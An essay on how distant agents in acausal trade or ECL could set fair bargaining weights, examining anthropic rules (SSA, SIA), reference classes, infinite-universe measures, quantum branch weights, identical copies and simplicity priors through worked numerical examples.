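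An updateless reasoner will reply that profit after the fact is the wrong test, since paying in the counterfactual mugging fails it too. This dispute is far from settled even when the beneficiaries share the agent's values. *Functional decision theory* recommends that agents choose as if they were fixing the output of their decision procedure wherever it runs, which can mean making sacrifices for versions of themselves that probably don't exist. According to *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, the philosopher William MacAskill considers this advice fatal to the theory and the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz calls it "insane", while the theory's defenders insist that it makes sense. In the coin case, the agent must accept even more, because those who would have benefited from the sacrifice also have different goals.

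If the question is about fairness rather than profit, the updateless answer has a simpler problem. When we give Ann the good without a coin toss, Bob exists and can complain. But when art lovers fill every universe and spend everything on art, nobody gets less than their share. Another type may have had an equal chance of existing, but its failure to exist leaves no one worse off. The equal-claims premise gives that type no claim either, because it was about occupied universes.

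This affects how we should read Treutlein's argument. If claims belong to the universes that exist, a type's high prior is evidence that the type has many universes, but does not itself create a claim. In the coin case, the prior share and the actual share are as far apart as they can be, and only the actual share has a plausible connection to fairness.

### Evidence that others do not share

Agents who want to follow the actual shares can't each use their own best estimate, because those estimates differ. Suppose type A is equally likely to be rare, occupying one universe in 1,000, or common, occupying one in ten. The prior probability of being type A is then about 5.1 per cent. An agent that learns it is type A becomes 99 per cent confident that the type is common, and estimates a 9.9 per cent chance that another player is type A. Agents of other types estimate that chance at about 4.8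 per cent. If all of them used their own estimates as exponents, they would aim at different compromises.

Armstrong describes this predicament in *Acausal trade: being unusual*. An unusual agent cannot tell distant agents that it exists, and only agents of its own type will revise their beliefs as it does. Such agents can expect little from trade. They are also under less pressure to cooperate, because how distant agents treat them barely depends on what they do.

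Using the prior avoids the disagreement, because every type can calculate it without knowing what the others have observed. This supports the ex ante standpoint better than the appeal to fairness does, but it is an argument about coordination. Using the prior can require a type to accept less weight than its numbers warrant. If type A turns out to occupy a tenth of all universes, an exponent of 5.1 per cent gives it only about half the weight that equal claims would support, and its members have good evidence of this that they cannot pass on to the other types.

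## How anthropic assumptions change the weights

Distant agents can use a prior to coordinate only if they all calculate the same one. In Treutlein's model they do, partly because everyone knows how many universes there are. When the number is uncertain, agents can agree on which worlds are possible and how probable each one is, yet still disagree about p(t) because they draw different inferences from their own existence.

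### When the number of universes varies

If the number of occupied universes is always *n*, a type's expected share is the expected number of universes it occupies divided by *n*. If the total *N* can vary, the expected share, E[N_t/N], can differ from the share of the expected total, E[N_t]/E[N], where N_t is the number of universes that type t occupies.

Suppose a fair coin decides between two worlds, where a *world* is one complete way that the whole collection of universes could turn out.

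| | Universes of type 1 | Universes of type 2 | Type 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A (chance 1/2) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| World B (chance 1/2) | 99 | 891 | 10% |
| Average of the two | 54 | 446 | 50% |

Averaging the shares gives each type 50 per cent. Averaging the numbers gives type 1 54 universes out of 500, or 10.8 per cent, and type 2 89.2 per cent. The first method weights both worlds equally, while the second weights world B 99 times as much as world A because it has 99 times as many universes.

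Treutlein's fairness remark is about expected numbers, which suggests using the second figure. But p(t) is the chance that a given player has type t, and it is unclear what that means when most of the players exist only in world B. The choice greatly affects how resources are split. If type 1 again values art and type 2 values knowledge, and nobody would produce anything without a compromise, art gets 50 per cent of resources with the first pair of exponents and 10.8 per cent with the second.

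### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

The two figures correspond to the two main rules of anthropic reasoning. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, so you favour worlds with more observers.

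In a standard example, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a room if it lands heads, or two people in identical rooms if tails. Someone who wakes up in one of these rooms and follows SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair and somebody would wake up either way. Under SIA the probability is 1/3, because only one of the three possible people exists after heads.

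Each civilisation in the two worlds counts here as one observer. Under SSA, a civilisation that doesn't yet know its type gives each world a probability of ½ and sees itself as a random member of whichever world is real. Its probability of being type 1 is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. Under SIA, it is equally likely to be any of 1,000 possible civilisations. Of these, 108 are type 1, so its probability of being type 1 is 0.108, and it is 99 per cent confident that it lives in world B.

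Under either rule, civilisations that learn their type come to disagree about what share of universes type 1 occupies, but they disagree much less under SIA. The table shows the share each expects, counting its own universe.

| Rule | Before learning its type | If it is type 1 | If it is type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 82% | 18% |
| SIA | 10.8% | 16.7% | 10.1% |

Repeating the coin toss many times would not show which rule is right. Type 1's share would average 50 per cent across worlds, but only 10.8 per cent of all the universes produced would be type 1. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) likewise concludes that neither long-run frequencies nor betting arguments clearly settle such cases.

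### Doomsday and the weight of art

The best-known objection to SSA is the Doomsday argument. Suppose humanity will total either 100 billion or 100 quadrillion people, and you are among the first 100 billion. Under SSA, you were certain to be this early if the total is small but had a one-in-a-million chance if it is large, so your early position is strong evidence that humanity will end soon. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) traces this argument and several stranger ones to SSA.

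In one thought experiment, Adam knows that if he and Eve have a child, they will have billions of descendants. He intends to have one unless a wounded deer limps past his cave. It would be extremely unlikely for him to be one of the first two people out of billions, so he can be almost sure that the deer will come. Bostrom accepts this conclusion, arguing that sound probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual positions. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* rejects it as absurd and argues that only SIA avoids it. Under SIA, your existence favours the larger population by a factor of a million and your early position favours the smaller one by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

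The same reasoning can change a bargaining weight. Suppose that every occupied universe has a serial number unrelated to its type, and that a civilisation discovers that its own number is between 1 and 10. Every civilisation in world A has a number in that range, but only one in 99 in world B does. Under SSA, the civilisation becomes 99 per cent confident that it is in world A, and the share of universes it expects type 1 to occupy rises from 50 to 89.2 per cent. Under SIA, its confidence in world A rises from 1 to 50 per cent, and it expects type 1 to occupy half of the universes.

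A civilisation numbered above 10 knows that it is in world B, where type 1 holds a tenth. If the exponents were updated on such discoveries, they would differ from place to place under either rule.

The two rules also agree if worlds A and B both exist as parts of one reality. There are then 1,000 universes, 108 of them type 1, so a random draw has a 10.8 per cent chance of picking type 1 under SSA as well. Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) contains a similar result. If you know that there are a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion each, the Doomsday argument has no net effect on your estimate of which kind you belong to. SSA and SIA give different weights only to the extent that the size of reality is uncertain.

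### Who belongs in the reference class

SSA also requires a choice of reference class. *Anthropic Bias* argues that the class can't be so wide that it includes rocks or so narrow that it leaves out everybody born before you. Many classes fall between these limits, and they give incompatible answers. Bostrom concludes that the choice is partly subjective, and that one person may legitimately choose differently at different times.

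This freedom is a serious problem for a bargaining weight. Suppose both worlds also contain bystanders, civilisations that take no part in the compromise because they reject evidential reasoning. If the reference class includes bystanders, type 1's probability relative to type 2's falls quickly, even though nothing about the two types has changed.

| Bystanders in each world | Exponent for art under SSA |
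|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 100 | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 11.6% |
| 10,000 | 10.9% |

With 100 bystanders, participants make up 10 of the 110 civilisations in world A but 990 of the 1,090 in world B, so being a participant is evidence for world B. As the number of bystanders grows, the result approaches 10.8 per cent, which is what SIA gives for any number of bystanders.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. They propose full indexical conditioning, which multiplies the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of being that person if you are drawn at random from the reference class. A larger population raises the first factor and lowers the second, so SIA's preference for large populations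 disappears. Without bystanders, the rule gives art 50 per cent, as SSA does.

Their argument about reference classes uses the example of a woman born in Wales. The Welsh share of the world's population is the British share multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain, so widening the class from Britain to the world just adds a factor. This is harmless if the two factors are independent, but in the bargaining case they are not, because the world with few participants is also the one where most participants love art. Evidence about one factor therefore changes beliefs about the other, and the exponent falls from 50 per cent to 17.3 per cent when the class expands to include 100 bystanders. Yet including bystanders in the class has no obvious connection to what art lovers are owed.

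### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA avoids these difficulties but has a famous problem, also due to Bostrom. In his example, physicists have two remaining theories, which the evidence supports equally. On one, the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the other, a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run an experiment that would decide between the theories, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them it is unnecessary because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

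A bargain based on SIA depends on large hypothetical populations in the same way. Suppose world B has a 1 per cent chance instead of 50. Each type then has an expected number of 9.9 universes, so the exponents are equal, even though it is 99 per cent likely that art lovers hold nine universes out of ten. Using expected shares instead would give art 89.2 per cent. An even less likely world could have the same effect if it were large enough. The exponents can thus depend mainly on the most populous hypotheses, which may be the ones agents know least about. If the expected number of universes is infinite, the calculation breaks down.

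*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that a world with more people is more likely to contain you, so updating on your existence is no stranger than any other use of evidence. It adds that SSA is just as presumptuous. If archaeologists found strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us, a follower of SSA would have to conclude that the data were probably wrong, because they would make our place in human history improbably late. The paper also recommends some doubt about SIA. An agent equally confident in the two rules would give art an exponent of 30.4 per cent in the original case, halfway between 50 and 10.8.

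Brewer and colleagues find similar overconfidence in an older rule from Radford Neal, under which your evidence is only that someone with your exact memories exists somewhere. They imagine a woman in a prison cell who knows nothing about the universe except that she exists. Her initial guesses about how often life and then observers arise are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Under Neal's rule, she becomes 99.9 per cent sure that life starts on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. Under full indexical conditioning, she learns only that observers are not so rare that there would probably be none.

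Adlam (2024) goes further in *Against Self-Location*, arguing that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences, those about who or where one is, is rationally compelling. Adlam concludes that it is presumptuous to draw conclusions about physics from these credences by any rule, and that from a practical point of view they only encode the agent's goals. If Adlam is right, neither 50 nor 10.8 per cent can serve as a neutral factual basis for a fair division.

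### Decisions without anthropic probabilities

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) shows how goals can replace these probabilities. Suppose everyone created by the machine, which makes one person after heads and two after tails, can buy a coupon for £*x* that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Because they are identical, they all make the same choice. Armstrong asks which policy they would have wanted to fix in advance, given only the coin's odds.

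Those who care about total winnings count the tails result twice, since two people win there. Their expected gain from buying is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)+\tfrac12(-x)=1-\tfrac32x,$$

so they buy at any price below £2/3, as if they followed SIA and thought tails twice as likely as heads. Those who care about average winnings expect ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, so they buy below £1/2, as if they followed SSA. The two groups have the same beliefs about the coin and differ only in what they want.

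If people who care about average welfare include ten outsiders in the average, the most they will pay rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches £2/3 (about 67p) as the number of outsiders grows. Armstrong therefore compares the choice of reference class to the choice of whose welfare to average.

The presumptuous philosopher also becomes less puzzling. Suppose the larger universe contains a trillion trillion copies of the philosopher and the smaller one contains a single copy. A selfish philosopher bets at even odds. A philosopher who cares about everyone's total winnings accepts bets at a trillion trillion to one, because in the larger universe every copy makes the same bet and the winnings add up.

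Participants in ECL have particular reason to be careful here, because they already treat their choices as evidence of what others do. Suppose someone who cares about totals reasons this way and also follows SIA. They give tails a probability of 2/3 and then double the winnings there, so they will pay up to 80p for the coupon. But a policy of buying at 75p loses 12.5p on average. SIA and the link between choices each account for the second person, so using both counts that person twice. Armstrong notes that an evidential reasoner using SSA generally makes the same choices as a causal reasoner using SIA.

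### Values on both sides of the scale

Treutlein's types resemble the people who care about totals, since their utilities add up across universes. Maximizing the total amount of art and maximizing the average amount per universe are the same goal when the number of universes is fixed, but different goals when it is uncertain.

This difference affects the disagreement point. If each type pursues its own goal, the two worlds contain, in expectation, an average of half a unit of art and half a unit of knowledge per universe. The same behaviour produces totals of 54 units of art and 446 of knowledge, out of a possible 500 of either. The table shows the share of all resources that the Nash solution gives to art when outcomes are judged before anyone knows their type.

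| Without a compromise | Exponents 50:50 (SSA) | Exponents 10.8:89.2 (SIA) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody produces anything | 50% | 10.8% |
| Each type pursues its own goal, and both care about averages | 50% | 31% |
| Each type pursues its own goal, and both care about totals | 9.1% | 3.0% |

Types that care about totals give world B extra influence through the disagreement point, before anyone chooses the exponents. Using SIA's exponents as well counts world B's universes again and cuts art's share from 9.1 to 3.0 per cent.

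Armstrong's theory explains why the rows differ but doesn't determine which column to use. Armstrong says it is incomplete for non-identical agents until someone adds a fair, or at least agreed, method of dividing the gains, and the exponents were supposed to be part of that method.

Also taking the exponents from the types' values would be circular. Suppose art lovers care about averages and knowledge lovers about totals. Art's exponent is 50 per cent if we count the art lovers' way and 10.8 per cent if we count the knowledge lovers' way. Choosing either method means siding with one party before the bargain begins.

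An arbiter with no interest in art or knowledge faces the same choice. Suppose that the arbiter must set a single exponent *w* for art, wants it to be close to art lovers' actual share of universes, and measures unfairness by the square of the error. If the errors in the two worlds matter equally, the arbiter minimises

$$\tfrac12(w-0.9)^2+\tfrac12(w-0.1)^2,$$

and *w* is 0.5. If an error matters more when it affects more universes, the arbiter minimises

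$$\tfrac12\cdot10\,(w-0.9)^2+\tfrac12\cdot990\,(w-0.1)^2,$$

and *w* is 0.108. Even an impartial judge therefore has to decide whether unfairness adds up across universes. The weights need not presuppose that art matters more than knowledge, but they do presuppose an answer to the question of totals and averages, on which the parties' own values may differ.

### Bargaining without a common prior

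Parties who follow different anthropic rules can agree that worlds A and B are equally likely and still disagree about p(t). Treutlein lists the common prior among the assumptions that are unrealistic for ECL, at least among humans, and warns that dropping it could reduce the gains from trade. Treutlein suggests an extension that would give each player their own prior. This would describe the disagreement, but each exponent would then have several candidate values, with no way to choose between them.

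Treutlein also asks, but doesn't answer, how much agents would lose by aiming at different compromises. In the present example the loss is small, and the disagreement mostly affects how the gains are divided. Suppose that all art lovers follow SSA, all knowledge lovers follow SIA, both care about averages, and without a compromise each type would pursue its own goal. Art lovers then spend 50 per cent of their resources on art, and knowledge lovers spend 31 per cent. If they all used one well-chosen split, both types' gains could be about 1.6 per cent larger.

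A greater danger is that agents with different anthropic views may not be similar enough for their choices to be evidence about each other's. Followers of each rule could then cooperate only among themselves. According to Treutlein's analysis of players who don't take part, excluding many players is not a problem in itself when there are enough universes, but it matters which types they belong to. Each group can make its own compromise if it includes both art lovers and knowledge lovers, but if the art lovers all follow one rule and the knowledge lovers the other, neither group has anyone with different values to trade with.

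The agents could fall back on what everyone accepts, as Armstrong does. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* similarly recommends thinking of yourself as all of your copies at once and relying on ordinary prior probabilities. In this case, the agents would agree on the coin's odds and on the number of universes in each world, but they would still have to choose between averaging shares and averaging numbers. Compromising on 30.4 per cent doesn't avoid the problem either, since that figure assumes equal confidence in SSA and SIA, which the parties may not have.

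The agents could instead give up prior weights. Neither equal exponents nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires a p(t), and neither requires an anthropic rule if outcomes are judged before anyone knows their type. When each type would otherwise pursue its own goal, both methods give art 50 per cent of resources if the types care about averages. If the types care about totals, equal exponents give art 9.1 per cent and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 9.5 per cent. The results still vary, but only with what the parties want, which a bargain should reflect anyway. The agents would have to accept the known defects of these methods, since equal exponents are sensitive to how finely types are divided and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is sensitive to unchosen options. They would also have to drop the idea that occupying more universes earns a type a larger exponent.

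## Infinite universes, quantum branches and identical copies

Equal exponents and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution do not require p(t), but agents who use them may still need to know how common each type is if the world is infinite. Treutlein expects that a solution to the ethics of infinite worlds would leave the conclusions of the finite model unchanged. In an infinite world, however, art lovers and knowledge lovers may both occupy infinitely many universes. The total amount of art is then infinite with or without a compromise, so no bargain can increase it. The agents can still compare averages per universe, but only if they know what proportion of universes each type occupies.

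### The same universes in a different order

Suppose we list infinitely many universes by type in the order 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. The proportion of type 1 among the first *N* universes approaches 1/2 as *N* grows. If we list the same universes in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and so on, the proportion approaches 2/3. Every universe still appears once, because neither type runs out. With *k* universes of type 1 for every universe of type 2, the proportion approaches *k*/(*k* + 1). The physicist Alan Guth makes the same point about whole numbers in *Eternal inflation and its implications*. Half of them are odd in the usual order, but two thirds are odd in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on.

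Comparing the sizes of the two infinite sets doesn't help, because in either list we can pair each type 1 universe with its own type 2 universe. By that standard, the types are always equally common.

In the art and knowledge example, the order affects the bargain even if the exponents are equal, because the proportions also determine the disagreement point. The table gives the share of resources that goes to art when each type would pursue its own goal if there were no bargain.

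| Order of the universes | Proportion of type 1 | Equal exponents | Exponents equal to the proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 2, … | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, … | 2/3 | 68% | 75% |

One natural reply is that universes have locations, and we shouldn't reorder them. If they are regions of a single infinite space, we can pick a starting point and count the universes of each type within ever larger spheres around it. As long as the types are evenly mixed on large scales, every starting point gives the same proportion of each type. Being close together has no moral importance, but this rule at least favours no location. It fails when the universes don't share a common space and time.

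Treutlein worries more about another kind of infinity, a continuum of value systems. An exact value system might then have a prior probability of zero, so Treutlein suggests grouping similar ones. Prior exponents work better here than equal exponents because they satisfy the splitting axiom.

### Cut-offs in eternal inflation

Cosmologists face this problem in the theory of eternal inflation. Janssen (2026) explains in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* that new bubble universes keep forming in a background that expands forever, each possibly with different physical constants. The theory predicts infinitely many universes of every possible kind. To say that one kind is more common than another, physicists need a *measure*, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of universes when plain counting fails. Janssen describes finding the right measure as an unsolved problem.

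Many proposed measures count only what happens before some cut-off, work out the proportions, and then move the cut-off ever further into the future. Universes have no unique order of formation, because none forms in another's future, so observers moving differently can disagree about which came first. There are many ways to define a common time, and they give different proportions.

One of them uses the time shown by clocks that drift along with the expansion. On Guth's figures, the number of universes then multiplies by about e^(10^37) every second, so at any cut-off almost all universes have only just formed. This leads to the *youngness paradox*. A civilisation one second more advanced than ours would need a universe at least one second older, and such universes are so much rarer that we could be practically certain the visible universe contains no such civilisation. Guth takes this as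 a sign that the measure is wrong.

If bargaining weights followed this measure, they would go to whichever type evolves fastest. *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* gives a toy model in which 2ⁿ new universes form at each time step *n*, and each lasts for many steps. Suppose that half the universes in every batch produce art lovers after one step and the other half produce knowledge lovers after eleven. If we count the civilisations that have appeared by a given time, art lovers outnumber knowledge lovers by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, because the later batches have not yet had time to produce knowledge lovers. If we instead follow every universe formed by that time to its end, the two types are equally common. Art's exponent is 99.9 per cent on the first method and 50 per cent on the second, although both describe the same infinite history.

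Another proposal, the *scale-factor cut-off*, stops counting when space has stretched by a fixed amount. According to *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010), this avoids the youngness paradox because regions that inflate rapidly for longer gain no enormous advantage. At the present rate of expansion, a type that needed an extra billion years to evolve would lose only about a fifth of its weight.

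Under the scale-factor cut-off, ordinary observers may be outnumbered by *Boltzmann brains*, observers that random fluctuations assemble in otherwise empty space. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) calculates that the ratio of such brains to ordinary observers is finite under this measure, but small only on certain assumptions about which kinds of universe are possible. If those assumptions fail and weight follows the number of observers, most of the weight goes to whatever goals the brains have. The agents could exclude Boltzmann brains on the ground that they vanish before they can help anyone, but then a type's weight would depend on what its members can contribute as well as on how common they are.

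*Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) argues that a measure that makes either mistake can't be trusted for any prediction. This is a sensible way to choose a measure for physics, where a good one should lead observers to expect roughly what they see, but it doesn't test whether the measure is fair. Two measures could agree on everything we might observe and still disagree about how common art lovers are in universes we will never see. Art lovers and knowledge lovers would then have reason to prefer one measure over the other, even though physicists would not.

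### Counting quantum branches

Quantum mechanics provides a much better supported measure. On the many-worlds interpretation, originated by the physicist Hugh Everett, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Each branch has an *amplitude*, a complex number. According to the Born rule, the squared size of this number matches the probability that physicists ordinarily give to its outcome.

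Suppose a quantum event early in a planet's history determines what its civilisation will value. Art lovers evolve in a branch with a squared amplitude of 3/4, and knowledge lovers in one with a squared amplitude of 1/4. Counting branches seems to give each type a share of one half. If the knowledge lovers then measure an irrelevant particle with nine possible outcomes, their branch splits into nine and the art lovers' share falls to a tenth, even though the nine branches still have a total squared amplitude of 1/4.

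Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, gives three reasons why the number of branches is not well defined. The physical process that separates branches only approximately determines where one ends and another begins. No single level of detail is the correct one for distinguishing them. And many processes that cause branching involve continuous quantities, such as position, which do not divide into a definite number of alternatives.

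Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, agrees that the old way of counting fails but defends a new one, which divides the outcomes into branches of equal amplitude and counts those. In the example, there are three such branches with art lovers for each one with knowledge lovers, which agrees with the Born rule. Saunders points out that Boltzmann, Planck and Einstein counted physical states in a similar way. This method gives the ratios a clear meaning, but it uses amplitude to define the units it counts. A further argument is therefore needed to show that civilisations in branches of equal amplitude have equal claims.

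As a bargaining weight, squared amplitude has two advantages over the other counts. It satisfies the splitting axiom, because when a branch splits, the squared amplitudes of its parts always add up to that of the original. It also prevents a type from increasing its total weight by causing more branching.

### Caring in proportion to weight

It is less obvious why squared amplitude should matter to anyone who believes that all the branches are real. Greaves answers that rational agents should care about their future branches in proportion to it. Suppose you can sign a form before a measurement. If you sign, one of your successors will get chocolate and the other will have to eat olives, which you dislike as much as you like chocolate. If you don't, neither will get anything. You should sign if the branch where your successor gets chocolate has the greater squared amplitude. Greaves doesn't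 claim to derive this principle from anything more basic. It resembles the principle that people should care about their future selves, which is also hard to justify to someone who doesn't.

The physicist Lev Vaidman calls the squared amplitude of a world its *measure of existence*. In *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron*, he says that there is in some sense "more" of one world than of another, though neither is more real. He writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, last revised June 2026), that people can't feel their measure of existence, however small. The measure of a present world would make a practical difference only if someone with technology far beyond ours could make whole worlds interfere with one another.

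Vaidman also gives the measure a role in belief. In his thought experiment, an experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and assistants carry the sleeper to room A or room B depending on a quantum result. Both successors wake up with their eyes closed, unsure which room they are in. Vaidman postulates that they should set their probabilities by the measures of the two worlds. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) argues that this later uncertainty explains why people should care about the branches unequally beforehand. If that is right, weighting branches by measure is not just a preference. But Adlam's objection to drawing conclusions from self-locating credences would apply here too.

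### Justice between branches

In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) objects that choosing between branches is a problem of distributive justice, because the choice affects many people who will all exist. In Price's example, a shark bites off a swimmer's leg, and a hospital offers to replace it with a copy of the other leg. The swimmer accepts a small risk of waking up with no legs. Then it turns out that the surgeons will copy the whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. Most people would be much less comfortable with this. Price thinks it would not reassure them to learn that the other ward is in a quantum branch of very low weight.

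The reason is that probability and branch weight justify discounting in different ways. We can largely ignore the person who would suffer from an improbable outcome because that person will probably never exist, but a person who suffers in a low-weight branch certainly exists. Price concludes that an agent could reasonably refuse to let any successor fall below a certain level for the sake of modest gains to others, whatever the weights.

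David Wallace replies in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009) that the standard theory already allows for much of this. An agent who worries about victims can treat bad outcomes as much worse and good ones as only slightly better, while still weighting branches by squared amplitude. The theory rules out only the extreme view that no benefit justifies a terrible outcome in any branch, however low its weight. On that view, raising the weight of a terrible branch from zero to just above zero would reverse the agent's preference.

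Price reports a different reply that Greaves gave in a 2007 panel discussion. In ordinary problems of justice the recipients are different people, whereas everyone who gains or loses from a quantum bet is a future version of the person who makes it. Price doubts that this matters, because people can care just as much about others as about future versions of themselves. But Greaves's distinction supports the objection when the bargain is between types. Such a bargain is a question of justice by Greaves's test, because knowledge lovers in a low-weight branch are not future versions of the art lovers elsewhere.

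Suppose that knowledge lovers exist only in branches with a total weight of 1 per cent, and art lovers occupy all the others. If both types value what happens in each branch in proportion to its weight, they can expect 0.99 units of art and 0.01 units of knowledge without a compromise. The Nash solution raises the amount of knowledge to 0.085 if the exponents are equal, but only to 0.016 if they match the weights. The knowledge lovers' gain is then about a twelfth as large.

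Their low weight would then count against them twice, in the disagreement point and in the exponents. Here too, including it in the exponents needs a separate argument. Vaidman's remarks don't provide one, because people in a low-weight branch are as real as anyone else and their lives feel the same to them.

Price suggests an alternative, *Outcome Egalitarianism*, that doesn't require counting branches. It treats all outcomes that occur as having the same kind of claim, without comparing them numerically. For types, the nearest equivalent is to give every existing value system the same exponent. This creates a serious problem, because quantum mechanics gives at least a tiny amplitude to almost any arrangement of matter, so almost any value system, however strange, will exist in some branch. If a million freak value systems each had the same exponent as art, art would have about a millionth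 of the total. Ignoring types of negligible weight would avoid this, but it would let weight affect whose claims count.

### One experience or two

Identical copies make it unclear what to count even in a finite world. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences (*Duplication*) or only one (*Unification*). In the earlier example with eleven universes, type A had 1,000 agents in one universe and type B had ten agents, each in a separate universe. If all of A's agents are identical copies and B's agents all differ, counting agents favours A by 100 to 1, but counting distinct experiences favours B by 10 to 1.

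Bostrom defends Duplication partly by arguing that Unification would make it harmless to copy a brain in severe pain. He also argues that in an infinite universe, chance processes almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody could then add to the pain or pleasure in the world, because every experience would already exist.

The third argument is that Unification would take away a reason to trust our measurements. If the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, a few observers in a large enough universe will still get a reading of 3.1 by mistake. We can trust our reading because far more observers see 2.7 than 3.1. Under Unification, each possible experience exists only once, so neither reading would be more common.

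This argument also counts against using Unification to set bargaining weights. Unification could avoid infinite counts, since there may be only finitely many distinct experiences. But in an infinite universe that contains all possible experiences, a type's weight would depend on how many different experiences its members could have, not on how often the type occurs, so art lovers would gain no weight from being a million times more common than knowledge lovers.

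When a mind is duplicated, the number of agents may be a matter of degree. Bostrom imagines taking a computer that runs a conscious mind and dividing each of its wires lengthwise with a layer of insulation. Once the insulation is complete, there are two computers and two experiences. If the insulation is thin enough to let some signals through, Bostrom argues, there can be a fractional number of experiences.

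Wei Dai's 2009 post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a case that supports the opposite view. A hundred identical simulations of our world are running on separate computers, and the money is about to run out. The operators can shut down all but one, or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of saving them all and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. On average one simulation survives either way, so someone who adds up the value of the copies would be indifferent. Dai prefers to save one for certain, which suggests that extra copies add little value.

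The preference might instead come from wanting our world to continue, which only the first option guarantees. One commenter tests this by supposing that somebody else is already running fifty more copies that are certain to survive, and finds indifference more reasonable in that case. But the test does not settle the matter, because someone who thinks that extra copies add very little would also care less about both options once there are fifty others.

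Dai notices that the intuition does not extend fully to quantum branches, since few people would be indifferent to dying just because versions of them survive in other branches. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* develops this tension by considering a theory on which one outcome is twice as likely as another because twice as many identical copies of you experience it. Someone who ignores the number of copies would have to ignore these probabilities too. If branch weight is anything like a number of copies, it is hard to dismiss copies and still care about branches in proportion to their weight.

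Bostrom's arguments also show less about bargaining than about welfare. An identical copy in pain may make things worse, but agents of one type still share a single payoff, whether or not their experiences count separately.

### Weighting by simplicity

A very different measure gives more weight to things with shorter descriptions. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s as a starting point for prediction. We write each description as a computer program and give an object that needs a program of *L* bits a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1, even though there are infinitely many programs.

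Under this weighting, a program has to describe a universe and then pick out the observer's place in it. Places that take longer to specify get less weight, so an infinite universe presents no special difficulty. Making copies also brings little advantage, because singling out one of a million copies takes about 20 more bits. Each copy therefore gets roughly a millionth of the weight, and the total hardly changes.

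The length of a program, however, depends on the programming language. Suppose the shortest description of a typical art lover takes 100 bits in one language and a typical knowledge lover's takes 103. The weights are then 8 to 1 in favour of art. Another language might have a short built-in command for some feature of the knowledge lovers' world, so that their description takes only 93 bits while the art lovers' still takes 100. The weights would then be 128 to 1 in favour of knowledge. Art's exponent is 89 per cent in the first language and 0.8 per cent in the second.

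Defenders can cite a theorem that description lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one can run in the other with a translator added. With enough data, this difference stops mattering for prediction. But in a bargain no further data arrive to outweigh it, and a 10-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. The agents also cannot calculate the weights exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for everything.

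Even if everyone agreed on a language, it would be hard to say why simplicity should affect a type's claim. A knowledge lover whose universe has complicated laws has done nothing to deserve less. Someone might still care more about simple universes, perhaps because they cannot care equally about infinitely many, but that preference doesn't determine what knowledge lovers are owed.

### Whose measure?

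If a measure only expresses how much an agent cares about different places, the bargain already accounts for it through the agent's utility function. The parties don't need to share a measure. Suppose art lovers order the universes so that two thirds are their own, while knowledge lovers use the order in which the types are equally common. Without a compromise, art lovers count 0.67 units of art per universe, and knowledge lovers count 0.50 units of knowledge.

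Under the Nash solution with equal exponents, art lovers then spend 73 per cent of their resources on art, and knowledge lovers spend 41 per cent. By their own standards, the art lovers end up with 0.78 units and the knowledge lovers with 0.64. Each type spends more on its own goal at home because it cares more than the other type does about what happens there. Both types gain without having to settle which order is correct.

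This isn't possible with prior exponents, because they require a single number for art's share of all universes. Choosing either 2/3 or 1/2 would again mean siding with one party.

A shared measure would avoid the conflict, and squared amplitude is the most plausible candidate. Agents who understand quantum mechanics have good reason to bet according to squared amplitude, whatever their goals, and might expect distant agents to do the same. Greaves adds an evolutionary explanation for why agents care about branch weight, which is that those who failed to look after their successors in high-weight branches left few descendants there.

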